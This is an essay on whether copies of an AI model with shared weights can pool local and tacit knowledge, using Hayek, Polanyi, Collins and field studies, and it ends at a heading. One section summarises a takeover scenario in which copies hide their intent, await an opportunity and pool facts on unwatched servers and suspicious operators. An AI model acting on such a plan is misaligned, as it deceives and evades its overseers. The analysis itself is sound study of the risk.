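# Whether shared model weights transmit knowledge of local circumstances

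## Hayek, Polanyi and the claim that AI copies can pool what they know

Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about how much of people's scattered knowledge anyone could gather in one place. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular places at particular moments, and that only the people there have it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Both arguments imply limits on what a central body can learn from the people who report to it. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now claim that these limits would apply far less to AI, because millions of internally identical copies of one model could exchange data quickly and pool what each observes in a way that no group of people can.

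The AI systems in question are mostly large language models. A model computes its output using a very large set of numbers called weights, which are set by training and determine how it responds to any input. An instance is one running copy of the model. A company can run many instances from the same weights at once, each with its own input and history. An instance's context is the input it works from, including instructions, documents, messages and its own earlier output. Suppose one instance is reading the stock list of a warehouse in Rotterdam while another, with the same weights, drafts a lease in Lima. The two would give much the same answer to a question about contract law, but the Lima instance would have no information about the Rotterdam stock unless somebody had put the list into its context too. Reading the list does not change the weights, because standard systems keep them frozen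 while they run, as the software company Workday notes in a 2026 report on an event with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Changing them takes more training. In what follows, pooling means making what one instance has observed available to the decisions of others.

### Hayek on the circumstances of time and place

Hayek asked whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should each plan for themselves. He thought the answer depended mainly on which arrangement would make fuller use of existing knowledge, which in turn depended on the kind of knowledge. He was prepared to leave scientific knowledge, by which he meant knowledge of general rules, to a body of well-chosen experts, though he added that somebody would still have to choose them well. He was interested in "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", or local knowledge for short. He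 wrote that almost everyone has some local knowledge that nobody else has.

Hayek's examples are ordinary commercial ones. A shipper earns a living by finding cargo for tramp steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half full. An estate agent knows almost nothing except which opportunities are open at the moment. An arbitrageur profits from differences in a commodity's price between places. Someone else knows of an idle machine, or of surplus stock that could keep a factory running through an interruption in supply. None of these people needs a deep understanding of their trade. The shipper may understand shipping no better than his rivals do, but he knows that a certain vessel has room, and that knowledge is worthless once the vessel has sailed.

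Hayek argued that such people could not simply report what they know to a planning office, partly because of the form the reports would take. A central authority works from statistics, and whoever compiles them has to lump together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars. A specific decision may depend on exactly those differences. He concluded that the planner has to find some way of leaving such decisions to the "man on the spot".

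The other part of his answer was that economic problems arise only because conditions change in ways people did not expect. If conditions held still, planners could gather knowledge slowly. But Hayek thought the apparent stability of an economy came from people making small adjustments every day, as when one supplier steps in at once after another fails to deliver. Sending all the relevant knowledge to a board, and waiting for the board to combine it and issue orders, would not solve a problem of that kind. The man on the spot also needs to know enough about the rest of the economy to fit his decisions to it, and in Hayek's account prices supply most of that knowledge.

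One part of Hayek's argument can fail without the other. His objection to statistics applies to summaries, so a centre that could read a million complete reports would escape much of it, though such a centre was not a serious possibility in 1945. His argument from change applies to any report that takes time to send, read and act on, whatever its format. Hayek also nowhere says that the shipper cannot describe what he knows.

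### Polanyi on skill

Polanyi studied that inability. Cyclists can keep a bicycle upright but generally cannot say how, and some ride well with an entirely wrong idea of how they do it. There is a rule for keeping balance, though people do not learn to ride by memorising it. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) states that a rider who is off balance by an angle *a* at speed *v* should turn toward the side of the lean, along a curve whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/*a*.

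Polanyi explained the gap by distinguishing what a person attends to from what he or she relies on. A pianist attends to the music and relies on many finger movements. Pianists who start watching their fingers can become unable to keep playing. Polanyi called awareness of the whole "focal" and awareness of the contributing particulars "subsidiary", and he described tacit knowing as attending from the particulars to the whole they make up. Because performers know the particulars only by what they contribute, they may be unable to identify them when asked.

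On this account, perception works the same way. Most people can recognise an acquaintance among thousands, but any description they gave would fit many strangers. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) cited the slide file that British police used to assemble likenesses of suspects. It held 550 facial characteristics, yet the resulting picture served only as one clue among others. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Polanyi also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock at those syllables, but could not identify them when questioned. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding for some years and accepted it in 1960.

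Teachers do pass such skills on, but Polanyi argued that instruction works only when the pupil, by his own effort, discovers something that neither he nor the teacher can put into words. He allowed that motion studies may make more of a skill explicit by identifying some of its muscular acts, and that this can help in training, though a learner still has to find the knack of combining them. He also held that even a fully explicit statement depends on someone's tacit understanding of it. A driving manual is useless to a person who cannot connect its words with the pedals. If that is right, readers always have to supply something they need that the message does not contain.

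Hayek's local knowledge and Polanyi's tacit knowledge are different, though people often cite the two together. The shipper's fact, that a ship leaves on Thursday with room for forty tons, is local but easy to state. Riding a bicycle is a skill that is hard to put into words but works on nearly any road. Some knowledge is both local and tacit, such as a mechanic's sense that one particular pump sounds wrong today. The distinction matters because a method that transmits one kind of knowledge may not transmit the other. A faster telegraph would have helped transmit the shipper's fact but not the cyclist's skill. Duplicating the cyclist, if anyone could do it, would duplicate the skill, because copying doesn't require putting it into words. But the duplicate wouldn't know about a ship that docked after the copying.

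### The pooling claim

Software is routinely copied in this way. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023), a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of the methods behind current AI, argued that when learning exploits the quirks of one particular analog machine, the knowledge is lost with that machine. Another machine can acquire it only by mimicking the first one's outputs, which is as slow as education. He contrasted this with digital models, which can run as exact copies on many machines, so that thousands of copies can study thousands of different datasets and average what they have learned.

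Hinton described the steps again in a June 2026 interview on the Big Technology Podcast, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Each copy sees different data and calculates how it would change its weights to learn from them. The copies then share their proposed changes, and each one applies the average. This makes them identical again, and each has benefited from the experience of the others. Hinton said that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits.

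Speech is much slower. A summary of one of Hinton's lectures on the site Stellar Moments puts a spoken sentence at roughly 100 bits and an exchange between two digital agents at a billion, a ratio of ten million. According to the abstract of his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, digital copies share information "millions of times" more efficiently than people. With the 2026 figure of a trillion bits, the ratio to the same sentence would be ten billion. The ratio varies because it depends on the size of the model, and it measures how much data the copies exchange, not how many facts any copy gains. A speaker picks the 100 bits in a sentence because the listener needs them, whereas an averaged update adjusts every connection, whether or not the copy needs the change.

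Hinton's examples also cover only one side of Hayek's distinction between general knowledge and knowledge of local circumstances. In another lecture that Stellar Moments summarises, he imagines a thousand students who each take one university course and, by sharing weights, all learn the content of the thousand courses. The summary gives the same explanation for how a chatbot can answer a question about filing dates for Slovenian taxes. Course content and tax deadlines are general knowledge, written down and valid for months or years, and weight sharing plainly helps a model accumulate a great deal of it. The half-empty steamer is a local and temporary fact, and the argument needs something more to cover facts of that kind.

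In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a version of Google in which AIs do all the work and all the management. He points out that Google's human chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can know little about the company, since he sees it through filtered reports, dashboards and strategic summaries. This is roughly Hayek's complaint about statistics, applied to a corporation. In Patel's firm a central AI, "mega-Sundar", sends out specialised copies of itself and learns from every customer conversation and engineering decision they see. The copies could share what they learn by averaging their weights, sending written summaries, passing on their internal states (the numerical activations that a model computes while it reads and writes), or having particular insights edited directly into the weights. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication,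 ever again" and thinks that the firm would preserve and share the tacit knowledge of all its copies.

In its strongest form, the claim is that the copies begin with the same skills, so nobody has to put those skills into words, and with the same model of the world, so a short message should mean to the receiver what it meant to the sender. They are also fast. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that developers will be able to run millions of instances of a powerful model, each absorbing information at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. And in Patel's firm no employee has private aims that would give it a reason to hold something back. Hayek's planner and his man on the spot would be the same model running in two places, and the planner could take in the particulars themselves instead of depending on statistics.

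Patel calls the essay loose speculation and says he is 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. It concerns future systems that can do nearly anything a person can. Patel says it is hard to improve on sending internal states to an exact copy of oneself, but the copies that do the firm's work are smaller, specialised models, not exact copies of the centre or of one another. He also expects the firm to still need profit and loss in a market as an outside check, because a very large company's internal planning can drift away from conditions around it. So even on his account, the centre learns some of what matters only through results.

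### What hangs on it

The claim bears on whether AI could overpower people. Most early arguments for that danger assumed a system far more intelligent than any human. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that numbers might be enough. He supposed that the first AI able to do roughly whatever a person can do at a computer would arrive around 2036, and that it would take far more computing power to train than to run. On the estimates he used, the computing power that had trained the system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thought a population of that size, with human-level skills, could defeat humanity if its members worked together.

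He said he was assuming that the copies would work together, and the post does not try to show how several hundred million of them would combine what they know. Yet parts of his scenario depend on their doing so. The copies are in companies all over the economy, mostly behave themselves, and wait for an opportunity to act together. Whether the opportunity has come would depend on changing local facts at thousands of sites, such as which servers are out of human reach, which operators have become suspicious, and which human allies are wavering. If the copies can pool these facts quickly, they can act on something close to a single view of their situation. Otherwise, they face the troubles of any very large organisation, and their number overstates their strength. Because they are spread through the economy, many of them would at least be at the sites where these facts arise.

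### The case against

Thinking Machines, a company that builds AI models, published the contrary view in July 2026. *The Future Worth Building Is Human* cites Hayek and Polanyi in arguing that chefs and shopkeepers work from know-how that outsiders cannot easily read, that differs from one shop to the next, and that they revise all the time. It argues that central planning failed because productive knowledge is like this, that more intelligence at the centre would not have saved it, and that collecting such knowledge for a centralised AI would meet the same obstacle. The company grants that intelligence alone is enough in chess and mathematics, where a person can state the goal in full and no relevant knowledge is hidden. Elsewhere it wants organisations to train their own models, weights included, on what their people know.

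Thinking Machines sells this kind of customisation and says openly in the statement that it benefits when its customers draw on their particular advantages. That incentive is a reason to read the argument carefully, but not to reject it. A more substantive difficulty is that the statement describes productive knowledge as tacit, local, fleeting and privately held all at once. Knowledge can have one of these properties without the others, as the steamer and the bicycle show, and the pooling claim has to be defended differently for each. The statement's examples also concern knowledge held by people, whereas Hinton and Patel are talking about what AI instances have themselves observed or learned, which an instance can copy or transmit in ways a chef cannot.

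Still, the statement points to a weakness in the pooling claim. An instance that works beside a shopkeeper receives only what the shopkeeper types or shows it, through what Thinking Machines describes as a small text box and a long wait. Identical copies cannot share what the shopkeeper never conveys to the instance. And if firms did take the company's advice and train their own weights, their models would become less alike, which would weaken the pooling claim because it depends on the copies being identical.

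Suppose an AI instance handles bookings at the dock where Hayek's half-empty steamer lies, and another instance with the same weights, a thousand miles away, has cargo to place. Both instances have whatever training taught them about freight, but the weights contain nothing about the space on this ship tonight. The dock instance can easily send the tonnage in a message, but it may not be able to convey its grounds for doubting the captain's figure. The other instance must also be able to use the information before the ship sails or somebody else takes the space.

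## What identical weights carry and what they leave out

The instance at the dock and the instance with cargo to place run the same calculation on different inputs. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through that calculation for a single token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model first turns its whole context into a list of numbers, *h*. It then gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score:

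*z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is a list of numbers that belongs to the token, and *b*ᵢ is a single correction for it. Both are weights, as are the numbers that the model uses to compute *h*. They stay the same from one conversation to the next, so a score can change only if the context changes *h*. The scores then become probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The operator sets the temperature, *T*. A lower temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. The program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process.

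Hydari and Iqbal give an example with invented numbers. A customer-support system has a refund request in its context, and it can look up the order, escalate the case, ask a question or refuse. These actions have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which at a temperature of 1 give probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Two copies with the same weights and the same context would compute the same probabilities, but one might draw the look-up and the other the escalation. Each draw becomes part of the context, so their later choices can differ widely. Even the draw is repeatable, because the "random" numbers come from a program that produces the same series whenever it starts from the same state.

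Rounding can also make identical weights produce different text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, describes a test in which the company asked one model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature to 0, so that the model always took the most probable token, but still got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, while 8 gave it as New York City. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can alter the last digits of a sum, and the server changed the order according to how many requests it was handling together. When the company rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts came out the same. Most systems do not do this, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect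 as a continuing problem in November 2026.

Two copies can differ through chance and rounding as well as through context. But neither a random draw nor the load on a server contains information about the place where a copy is working. If one copy has information about its surroundings that another lacks, that information must be in its context.

### Two shops and a failed freezer

Suppose a grocery chain runs one copy of a model in its Mill Road shop and another in its Station Street shop, and each copy decides every evening whether to order frozen food. Tonight the freezer at Mill Road has failed, so only Station Street should order. But both contexts still contain only the chain's standing instructions.

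With the same weights and the same context, both copies give ordering the same probability, *p*. If each takes the likelier option, both order or both hold back, and one shop gets the wrong decision. If they draw independently, the chance that both shops get the right decision is *p* for Station Street times 1 − *p* for Mill Road, which is never more than a quarter. Better training cannot raise this limit, because it changes *p* in both shops together. The chain could train the model on the statement that it is at Mill Road and its freezer has failed, but then the Station Street copy would have the same statement in its weights, and it would be false there.

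If the Mill Road copy's context now includes the shop's name and a freezer reading of 9 degrees, *h* changes, which changes the scores, so *p* can fall close to zero at Mill Road and stay high at Station Street. The new line is very short, and the weights supply everything else the decision needs: that food thaws at 9 degrees, that a shop shouldn't refreeze it and sell it, and that tomorrow's delivery would have nowhere to go. The Station Street copy has the same knowledge and would have made the same decision from the same line.

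### Copying what nobody can state

Some of what the weights supplied in that example is general knowledge, the kind Hayek would have left to experts. Some of it is closer to habit, such as treating "9 degrees" as an emergency on a freezer but not on a wine rack. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) gives the example of an email refusing an employee a raise. A model will probably write something professional and conciliatory, although no programmer has specified the tone or defined "conciliatory", because it has learned from many such messages. The paper describes this as tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, since people who write tactful letters cannot fully explain how they do it.

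A company can duplicate this ability by copying a file of numbers, even though nobody can currently write out what the file encodes as a set of rules. The new copy skips the effort of discovery that Polanyi thought every pupil needs. Dwarkesh Patel's claim that a copied engineer would keep its tacit knowledge is therefore sound for any skill in the weights, but it needs qualifying for what an instance learns on the job. If an instance has spent a week on one company's software and has notes on the odd parts in its context, a fresh copy of the weights starts without those notes unless the operator copies the context too.

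Copying an AI's weights, like duplicating a cyclist, removes Polanyi's obstacle but not Hayek's. The grocery chain can install the same unspoken competence in a thousand shops overnight, but it still has to send them a message if they are to know that the Mill Road freezer has failed. A human shopkeeper is in nearly the opposite position, since she can report the freezer by telephone in ten seconds but may need years to train a successor.

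### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that there are at least three kinds of tacit knowledge, which this contrast treats as one. He argues that people confuse them because they mostly occur together and feel alike to anyone who lacks them.

His first published paper, in 1974, was about how scientists learned to build a new device, the TEA-laser. In the 1971 dissertation behind it, he had compared the process to learning a language rather than collecting separate bits of information. Decades later he concluded that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge had been what he calls relational, meaning that it was tacit for no deep reason. A scientist may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what a colleague needs to know. Relational knowledge can be put into words, at least a bit at a time, but until then the only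 way to get it is to spend time with a person who has it.

Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill. The Chicago Reference summary of Collins's 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* gives the example of balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Taber's 2013 review of the book, explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society and compares the brains of its members to the connected neurones of a single brain. Collins's example is a master baker. He argues that machines can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. He thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. He sees no way to make collective knowledge explicit by small steps from what is known now, though he allows that a genius might find one tomorrow.

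Copying weights works very well for transferring physical skills. If a robot has learned to handle soft fruit, another robot of the same build can run the same weights, and no one has to describe the grip. A robot with a longer arm would need some more training.

Collective knowledge is a harder case, and Collins was writing before large language models. These models learn from text that communities have written, and the tactful email suggests that they can absorb much of a community's sense of what is fitting without anyone spelling it out. That counts against his expectation about small steps. He could reply that he never denied that machines can do things. He holds that we should not call what they have knowledge, because they do not share our social life. For pooling, it matters more that a community's standards keep changing. The copies' weights carry the standards of their training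 text, so they would not reflect a change that the baker at Mill Road would have noticed, such as customers there beginning to prefer darker bread this spring.

Copying weights does least to spread relational knowledge. If a laser builder never thought to mention a detail, it is unlikely to be in any training text. The same is true of the fact that a freezer at Mill Road is unreliable, which everyone there already knows. Either fact is easy to state once someone asks for it. Collins's division therefore places part of what people call tacit knowledge within Hayek's knowledge of particular circumstances. Some of what looks like an expert's wordless skill consists of facts about a particular apparatus or shop, and a copy of the weights will lack them however skilled it is.

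### The customer-support study

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also provide the best field evidence that a model can spread skilled practice. They studied a large American company that sells business software to small firms and answers their technical questions by chat. Most of its support staff worked in the Philippines. An outside developer supplied an assistant built on a version of OpenAI's GPT language model and trained it further on the company's past chats, labelled by outcome and by whether the person answering was a top performer. During chats, the assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, which staff could use, edit or ignore.

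The data cover 5,172 workers and about 3 million chats. Most of the rollout took place in autumn 2020 and the following winter. Workers got access at different times because the developer could train only a few at once and the company had a limited budget. The economists could therefore compare each worker's results before and after access with those of colleagues who did not yet have it, adjusting for length of service. Access raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 0.30 from a base of 1.97, or 15%. In a pilot that randomly assigned about 50 workers, access had effects of similar size among the 22 treated workers whom the economists could identify.

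Brynjolfsson and colleagues found very uneven gains. Less skilled and less experienced workers solved about 30% more problems per hour, and the least skilled fifth gained 36%. Workers with two months' service who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' service who didn't. The most skilled fifth did not become more productive, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. This is the pattern to expect if the model had learned the best workers' methods and was passing them to the rest, since the best workers had little to learn from their own methods.

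Two further results support that reading. When the assistant broke down, workers who had used it for about three months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Those who had used it for only a month showed little such benefit. The text similarity between low-skilled and high-skilled workers' chats also rose after the assistant arrived, from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale of 0 to 1. The economists call the text comparison only suggestive, because the customers' questions may have changed as well.

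Some of the gain may have come from explicit knowledge rather than tacit skill, since the links led to written documents and could have helped novices find the right page quickly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found that an assistant improved how staff dealt with customers, but it did not improve the rate at which they solved problems, and it disrupted the work of the top performers. A good manner may be easier to spread than a correct diagnosis, although two workplaces are limited evidence.

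The study does not show that the model spread local facts, and an example in one of its footnotes explains why it could hardly have done so. A customer writes that she can't track her employees' hours on business trips. Only the premium version of the software has that feature. If she has the premium version, the worker needs to find out what is broken, and if she has the standard version, she needs to upgrade. The model's weights can hold both rules, learned from old chats, but the model can tell which one applies only from the current chat, where she may have mentioned her version a few lines earlier. The study does not measure whether one worker's discovery in the morning helped another that afternoon. Managers could share such news at a weekly meeting, such as the fix for a new bug or a change in tax.

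### What training leaves out

The weights contain no record of the Mill Road freezer's failure because it happened after training ended. Developers gather training text up to a date called the training cutoff, and the weights contain nothing about later events. Every copy has the same cutoff, no matter how many are running. An instance with access to a news site or the chain's maintenance log can read about later events, but that information comes through its context.

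Other facts are older than the cutoff but were never written down. The manager at Mill Road may have noticed in March that the freezer door sticks on humid days, and dealt with it by shoving the door. A developer who collected every document the chain ever produced would not find this, because it exists only as the manager's habit.

Even a recorded fact can also fail to leave a usable trace in the weights. Training adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to predict an enormous body of text. A fact that appears in ten thousand documents shifts them the same way ten thousand times, whereas a fact in one delivery note shifts them once, and the rest of training may overwrite that change.

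In the support study, two topics, payroll and account access, made up half of all chats, and sixteen made up over 90%. The assistant shortened chats by about 10% on the two most common topics, 14% on moderately rare topics, and 11% on the rarest tenth. The economists suggest that workers already knew the common answers, while the assistant may have had too few examples to learn from on the rarest topics. When it had too little training data for a situation, it offered no suggestion. These figures measure how much the assistant helped people, not how often it was right, and it ran on a model that is now several generations old. Larger models trained on more text can learn rarer facts. But even the rarest topics in the study, such as court-ordered deductions from wages for child support, come up again with other customers, whereas the failure of a particular freezer on a particular night happens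 only once.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) take the opposing view in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, arguing that AI is steadily turning local knowledge into something a distant office can hold. They say that software can digitise archives and operating records, and that models can extract an expert's know-how from transcripts or recordings of eye movements. Models can also find patterns that no person could list, as they do in detecting fraud. The results go into "databases, embeddings, and model weights", which a company can copy for next to nothing. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image.) A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that analysing detailed till data at Walmart's headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, can now reverse that advantage.

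They are right that much of what Hayek called local is now recorded somewhere, and a model's weights could well encode a taste for peppermint that lasts for years. But their phrase groups databases with weights, and the two work differently. This afternoon's sales reach Bentonville through a data feed. A model there can use them at once if they enter its context, but its weights contain nothing about them until someone retrains it. The Walmart example is evidence that fast records can do a great deal, but it gives no reason to think that sharing weights would let one shop's copy know what was happening in another shop.

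### Knowing everything except which copy it is

Suppose the chain removed all these gaps by recording everything that happens in every shop and training the model on it each night without losing anything. Both copies' weights would then include the fact that the freezer at Mill Road failed at two in the morning, but neither copy could tell from its weights whether it was the one at Mill Road.

The philosopher David Lewis (1979) described the same predicament in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, using two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every truth about their world, including that there are two such gods and what each does, but neither knows which one he is.

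Lewis used the case against a common theory of belief. The theory holds that believing something means accepting a proposition, which Lewis took to be a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been. Learning that glue dissolves in acetone means ruling out the worlds in which it doesn't. The gods have already ruled out every world except their own, so they have no propositions left to learn. But a god who found out that he lived on the tallest mountain would surely have learned something. Lewis concluded that the god had come to ascribe a property to himself, rather than to accept a new proposition. The other god lacks that property, although both live in the same world. Lewis called beliefs of this kind *de se*, or about oneself.

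He also guessed that the gods might be ignorant because they see every part of their world equally perfectly, and so cannot tell which view is their own. A copy that received the sensor readings from all the chain's shops in one undifferentiated stream would be in a similar position. It would have more information than any shopkeeper but no indication of which shop it was supposed to run.

Beliefs about oneself seem to matter because people act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) discusses an example from the philosopher John Perry in which a bear attacks John, one of two hikers. Both believe that the bear is attacking John, but John curls into a ball while his companion runs for help. They act differently even though they agree about the state of the world, and the obvious explanation is that only John believes that the bear is attacking *him*.

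Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever disagree, arguing that the hikers differ in what they can do and that explaining their behaviour requires no special kind of belief. Both hikers want John to curl up, but only John can make it happen directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts about whether this can account for all human action. The proposal is quite practical for software, though. The chain could let both copies issue the command "cancel the frozen order for Mill Road" and give only one of them permission to carry it out. This would cancel the right order without either copy needing to represent which shop it was in. But every command would have to name its object in full, and each copy would have to consider every shop in the chain, or at least every shop with a problem. A copy that can cancel "tonight's order" has to get its own location from some source.

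The chain can usually give the copy its location easily, by putting "you are at Mill Road" into the context when it starts the copy. The gods have nobody to tell them where they live. Lewis uses another of Perry's cases to discuss how a person might manage without being told. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the library at Stanford University. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but still doesn't know who or where he is. Lewis thought the books could help him, but only in combination with what he sees around him. If he concludes from them that exactly one person in the world is in a situation that looks like his, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens on the sixth floor, he can work out that he is that person.

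An unlabelled copy could do the same. If its context contains a freezer reading of 9 degrees and the chain's records list only the Mill Road freezer at that temperature, it can infer that it is at Mill Road. If a power cut has warmed the freezers in three shops to the same temperature, the reading is not enough, and the copy would need another observation from the place itself, such as the name on the shopfront across the street.

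## Noticing, recording and judging on the spot

A copy can identify its shop from the name on a sign across the street only if somebody has pointed a camera that way, the software passes the right frame to the model, and the copy treats the sign as worth reading. Steps like these have to happen for every local fact before another copy can use it.

Suppose a bank uses an instance with a camera and a microphone to observe a meeting where a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. The sensors capture part of what happens, and the software turns part of that into input for the model. If the software samples one video frame per second, for example, the input may not include a glance lasting a third of a second. Much of the input has almost no effect on the instance's output. The instance writes a note: "Owner wants 90 more days. Blames a customer who pays late. Seemed tense." It then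 concludes that the bank should see the latest accounts before it agrees.

Each step loses information, so it matters what the bank sends on. A copy at head office that receives only the conclusion can only accept or reject it. With the note, it can reach its own conclusion, but only from three short sentences. With the recording, it can redo every step except the capture.

### The bank manager's suspicion

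The loan meeting comes from *AI won't fix central planning*, a 2026 essay by the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists. During the meeting, a human bank manager senses that something isn't right. She is responding to the owner's posture, the rhythm of his speech and differences from their past meetings, but she could not list these cues, for the reasons Polanyi gave. The essay replies to people, including Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who think that AI could do much of the work of markets. It argues that their systems could not obtain what the manager knows.

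Cosmos Institute's main argument is that every dataset carries the tacit knowledge of whoever chose what to measure. A bank that wanted to train a model on such meetings would have to decide what to record. It might keep the transcript, some financial figures and the outcome of the loan, but leave out the handshake and some of the pauses. Anyone who tells a system to look for signs of trustworthiness has already decided what the signs are, which is the judgement the system was supposed to supply. A system trained on the data would not detect when the chosen categories stopped fitting the case.

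The essay also argues that having the facts is different from acting on them, using an example from the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother with a teething child buys a toy from a travelling salesman for five dollars, and the child calms down. She then sees that the toy is only some marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have made in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts she needed but had not thought to act on them. A planner who collected every fact in an economy might likewise not think to act on them.

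According to the essay, there is also knowledge that does not exist until somebody tries something. Akio Morita, a co-founder of Sony, launched the Walkman in 1979 although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Nobody could have gathered knowledge of that demand beforehand, because the product helped create it.

### Keeping the whole recording

The essay anticipates the obvious reply that the bank can keep the raw video and sound and let the model find the cues. A microphone left on during the meeting picks up the pauses whether or not anyone thinks they matter. The bank still has to choose where to put the camera and which outcomes to train on, but these choices are much coarser than a list of signs of trustworthiness. If the owner defaults a year later, the bank can also search the recording for something nobody had in mind at the time, whereas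 the manager has only her memory of the meeting.

Cosmos Institute answers that people make direct perceptual contact with the world, while data has always been shaped before it arrives. But the manager's senses are selective too. She may be looking down at her papers when the owner glances at his business partner. She and the camera miss different things.

Driving was long a standard example of a skill that nobody could pass on. Polanyi wrote that schooling in the theory of the motorcar could not replace a driver's skill. Cars now drive themselves. As with the tactful letters, a system can learn the skill from examples without anyone stating its rules. Cosmos Institute accepts the example but thinks it proves little. It says driving mostly involves seeing things and moving in a constrained physical setting, whereas the manager interprets intentions and social meanings through a framework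 she has built up over years. It thinks more processing power is irrelevant to that difference.

An experiment with a card game suggests that more capable models are better at one simple kind of social inference. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) used Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. Each player had one of two hidden conventions for interpreting hints. Language models read transcripts of the first two rounds of 250 games and had to name each player's convention. The only evidence available was from players who had received a hint. For those players, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. Choosing between two conventions is far easier than judging a borrower, so the result doesn't show how well a model would do in the bank.

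### Replaying the meeting to another copy

A model's judgement does not have to be made in the meeting room, whether or not it is as good as the manager's. A person's judgement is harder to reproduce elsewhere. If the manager sends the recording to a colleague at head office, the colleague may see nothing wrong without her years of experience with this client. A copy of the model at head office that receives the same context as the copy in the meeting room, including the notes from earlier meetings with the owner, will weigh the evidence in the same way, and nobody has to explain which pauses mattered.

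Because the model that judges can be copied, only the context is scarce. The bank can give the model the recording as often as it likes and ask a different question each time. It can also add information that only head office has, such as the fact that the customer the owner blames has paid three other suppliers on time. With the combined context, the model could make a better judgement than anyone in the room could have made.

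Beaumaster and Schrater's experiment gives some idea of how closely copies' judgements match. They took four answers from each model on each transcript. When one answer from Opus 5.5 was wrong about a player who had received a hint, the other three were wrong about the same player 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. The stronger model made fewer mistakes, but its copies were more likely to share them. Copies' tendency to judge alike lets a bank move a judgement to head office, but it also makes the head-office copy a poor check on that judgement.

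### What a replay cannot recover

A replay cannot restore what the sensors missed. If the room has no sensor for smell, the head-office copy cannot detect alcohol on the owner's breath. If the camera faces away from the window, the copy has no evidence of the van outside collecting the owner's machinery. The copy may also have no sign that anything is missing, because a transcript of a meeting looks complete whether or not something important happened off camera.

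Better sensors can narrow that gap, but they can't record answers to questions nobody asked. Suppose the owner mentions in passing that he has changed suppliers. The manager might ask why and learn that the old supplier had stopped giving him credit. If an instance in her place moves on to repayment dates, the recording will contain the remark but not the reason, however many copies study it. The head-office copy may notice that somebody should have asked, and the bank can phone the owner the next day, but by then he will have had time to prepare his answer.

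Questions also change how people behave. A blunt question may make the owner guarded for the rest of the meeting, and a sympathetic one may lead him to mention a debt he had meant to hide. Two copies that took different approaches would come away with different evidence, and neither could find out what the other approach would have produced. Cosmos Institute is right that the manager's tone and questions are part of the interaction, and keeping raw video doesn't solve this problem. But this is an objection to passive observation, not to AI as such, because an instance in the room can ask questions too, as the essay allows when it considers a system that develops its own way of probing.

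Pooling reports early enough can help the instance decide what to ask. It is much more likely to ask about the supplier if its context includes a report from another branch that the supplier has just cut off three customers. The same report is less useful if it arrives an hour after the meeting. The instance also has to be good at asking. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) reports that average success in customer-service tests fell from 74% to 45% when agents had to discover which of six participants could help them.

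### Having something at stake

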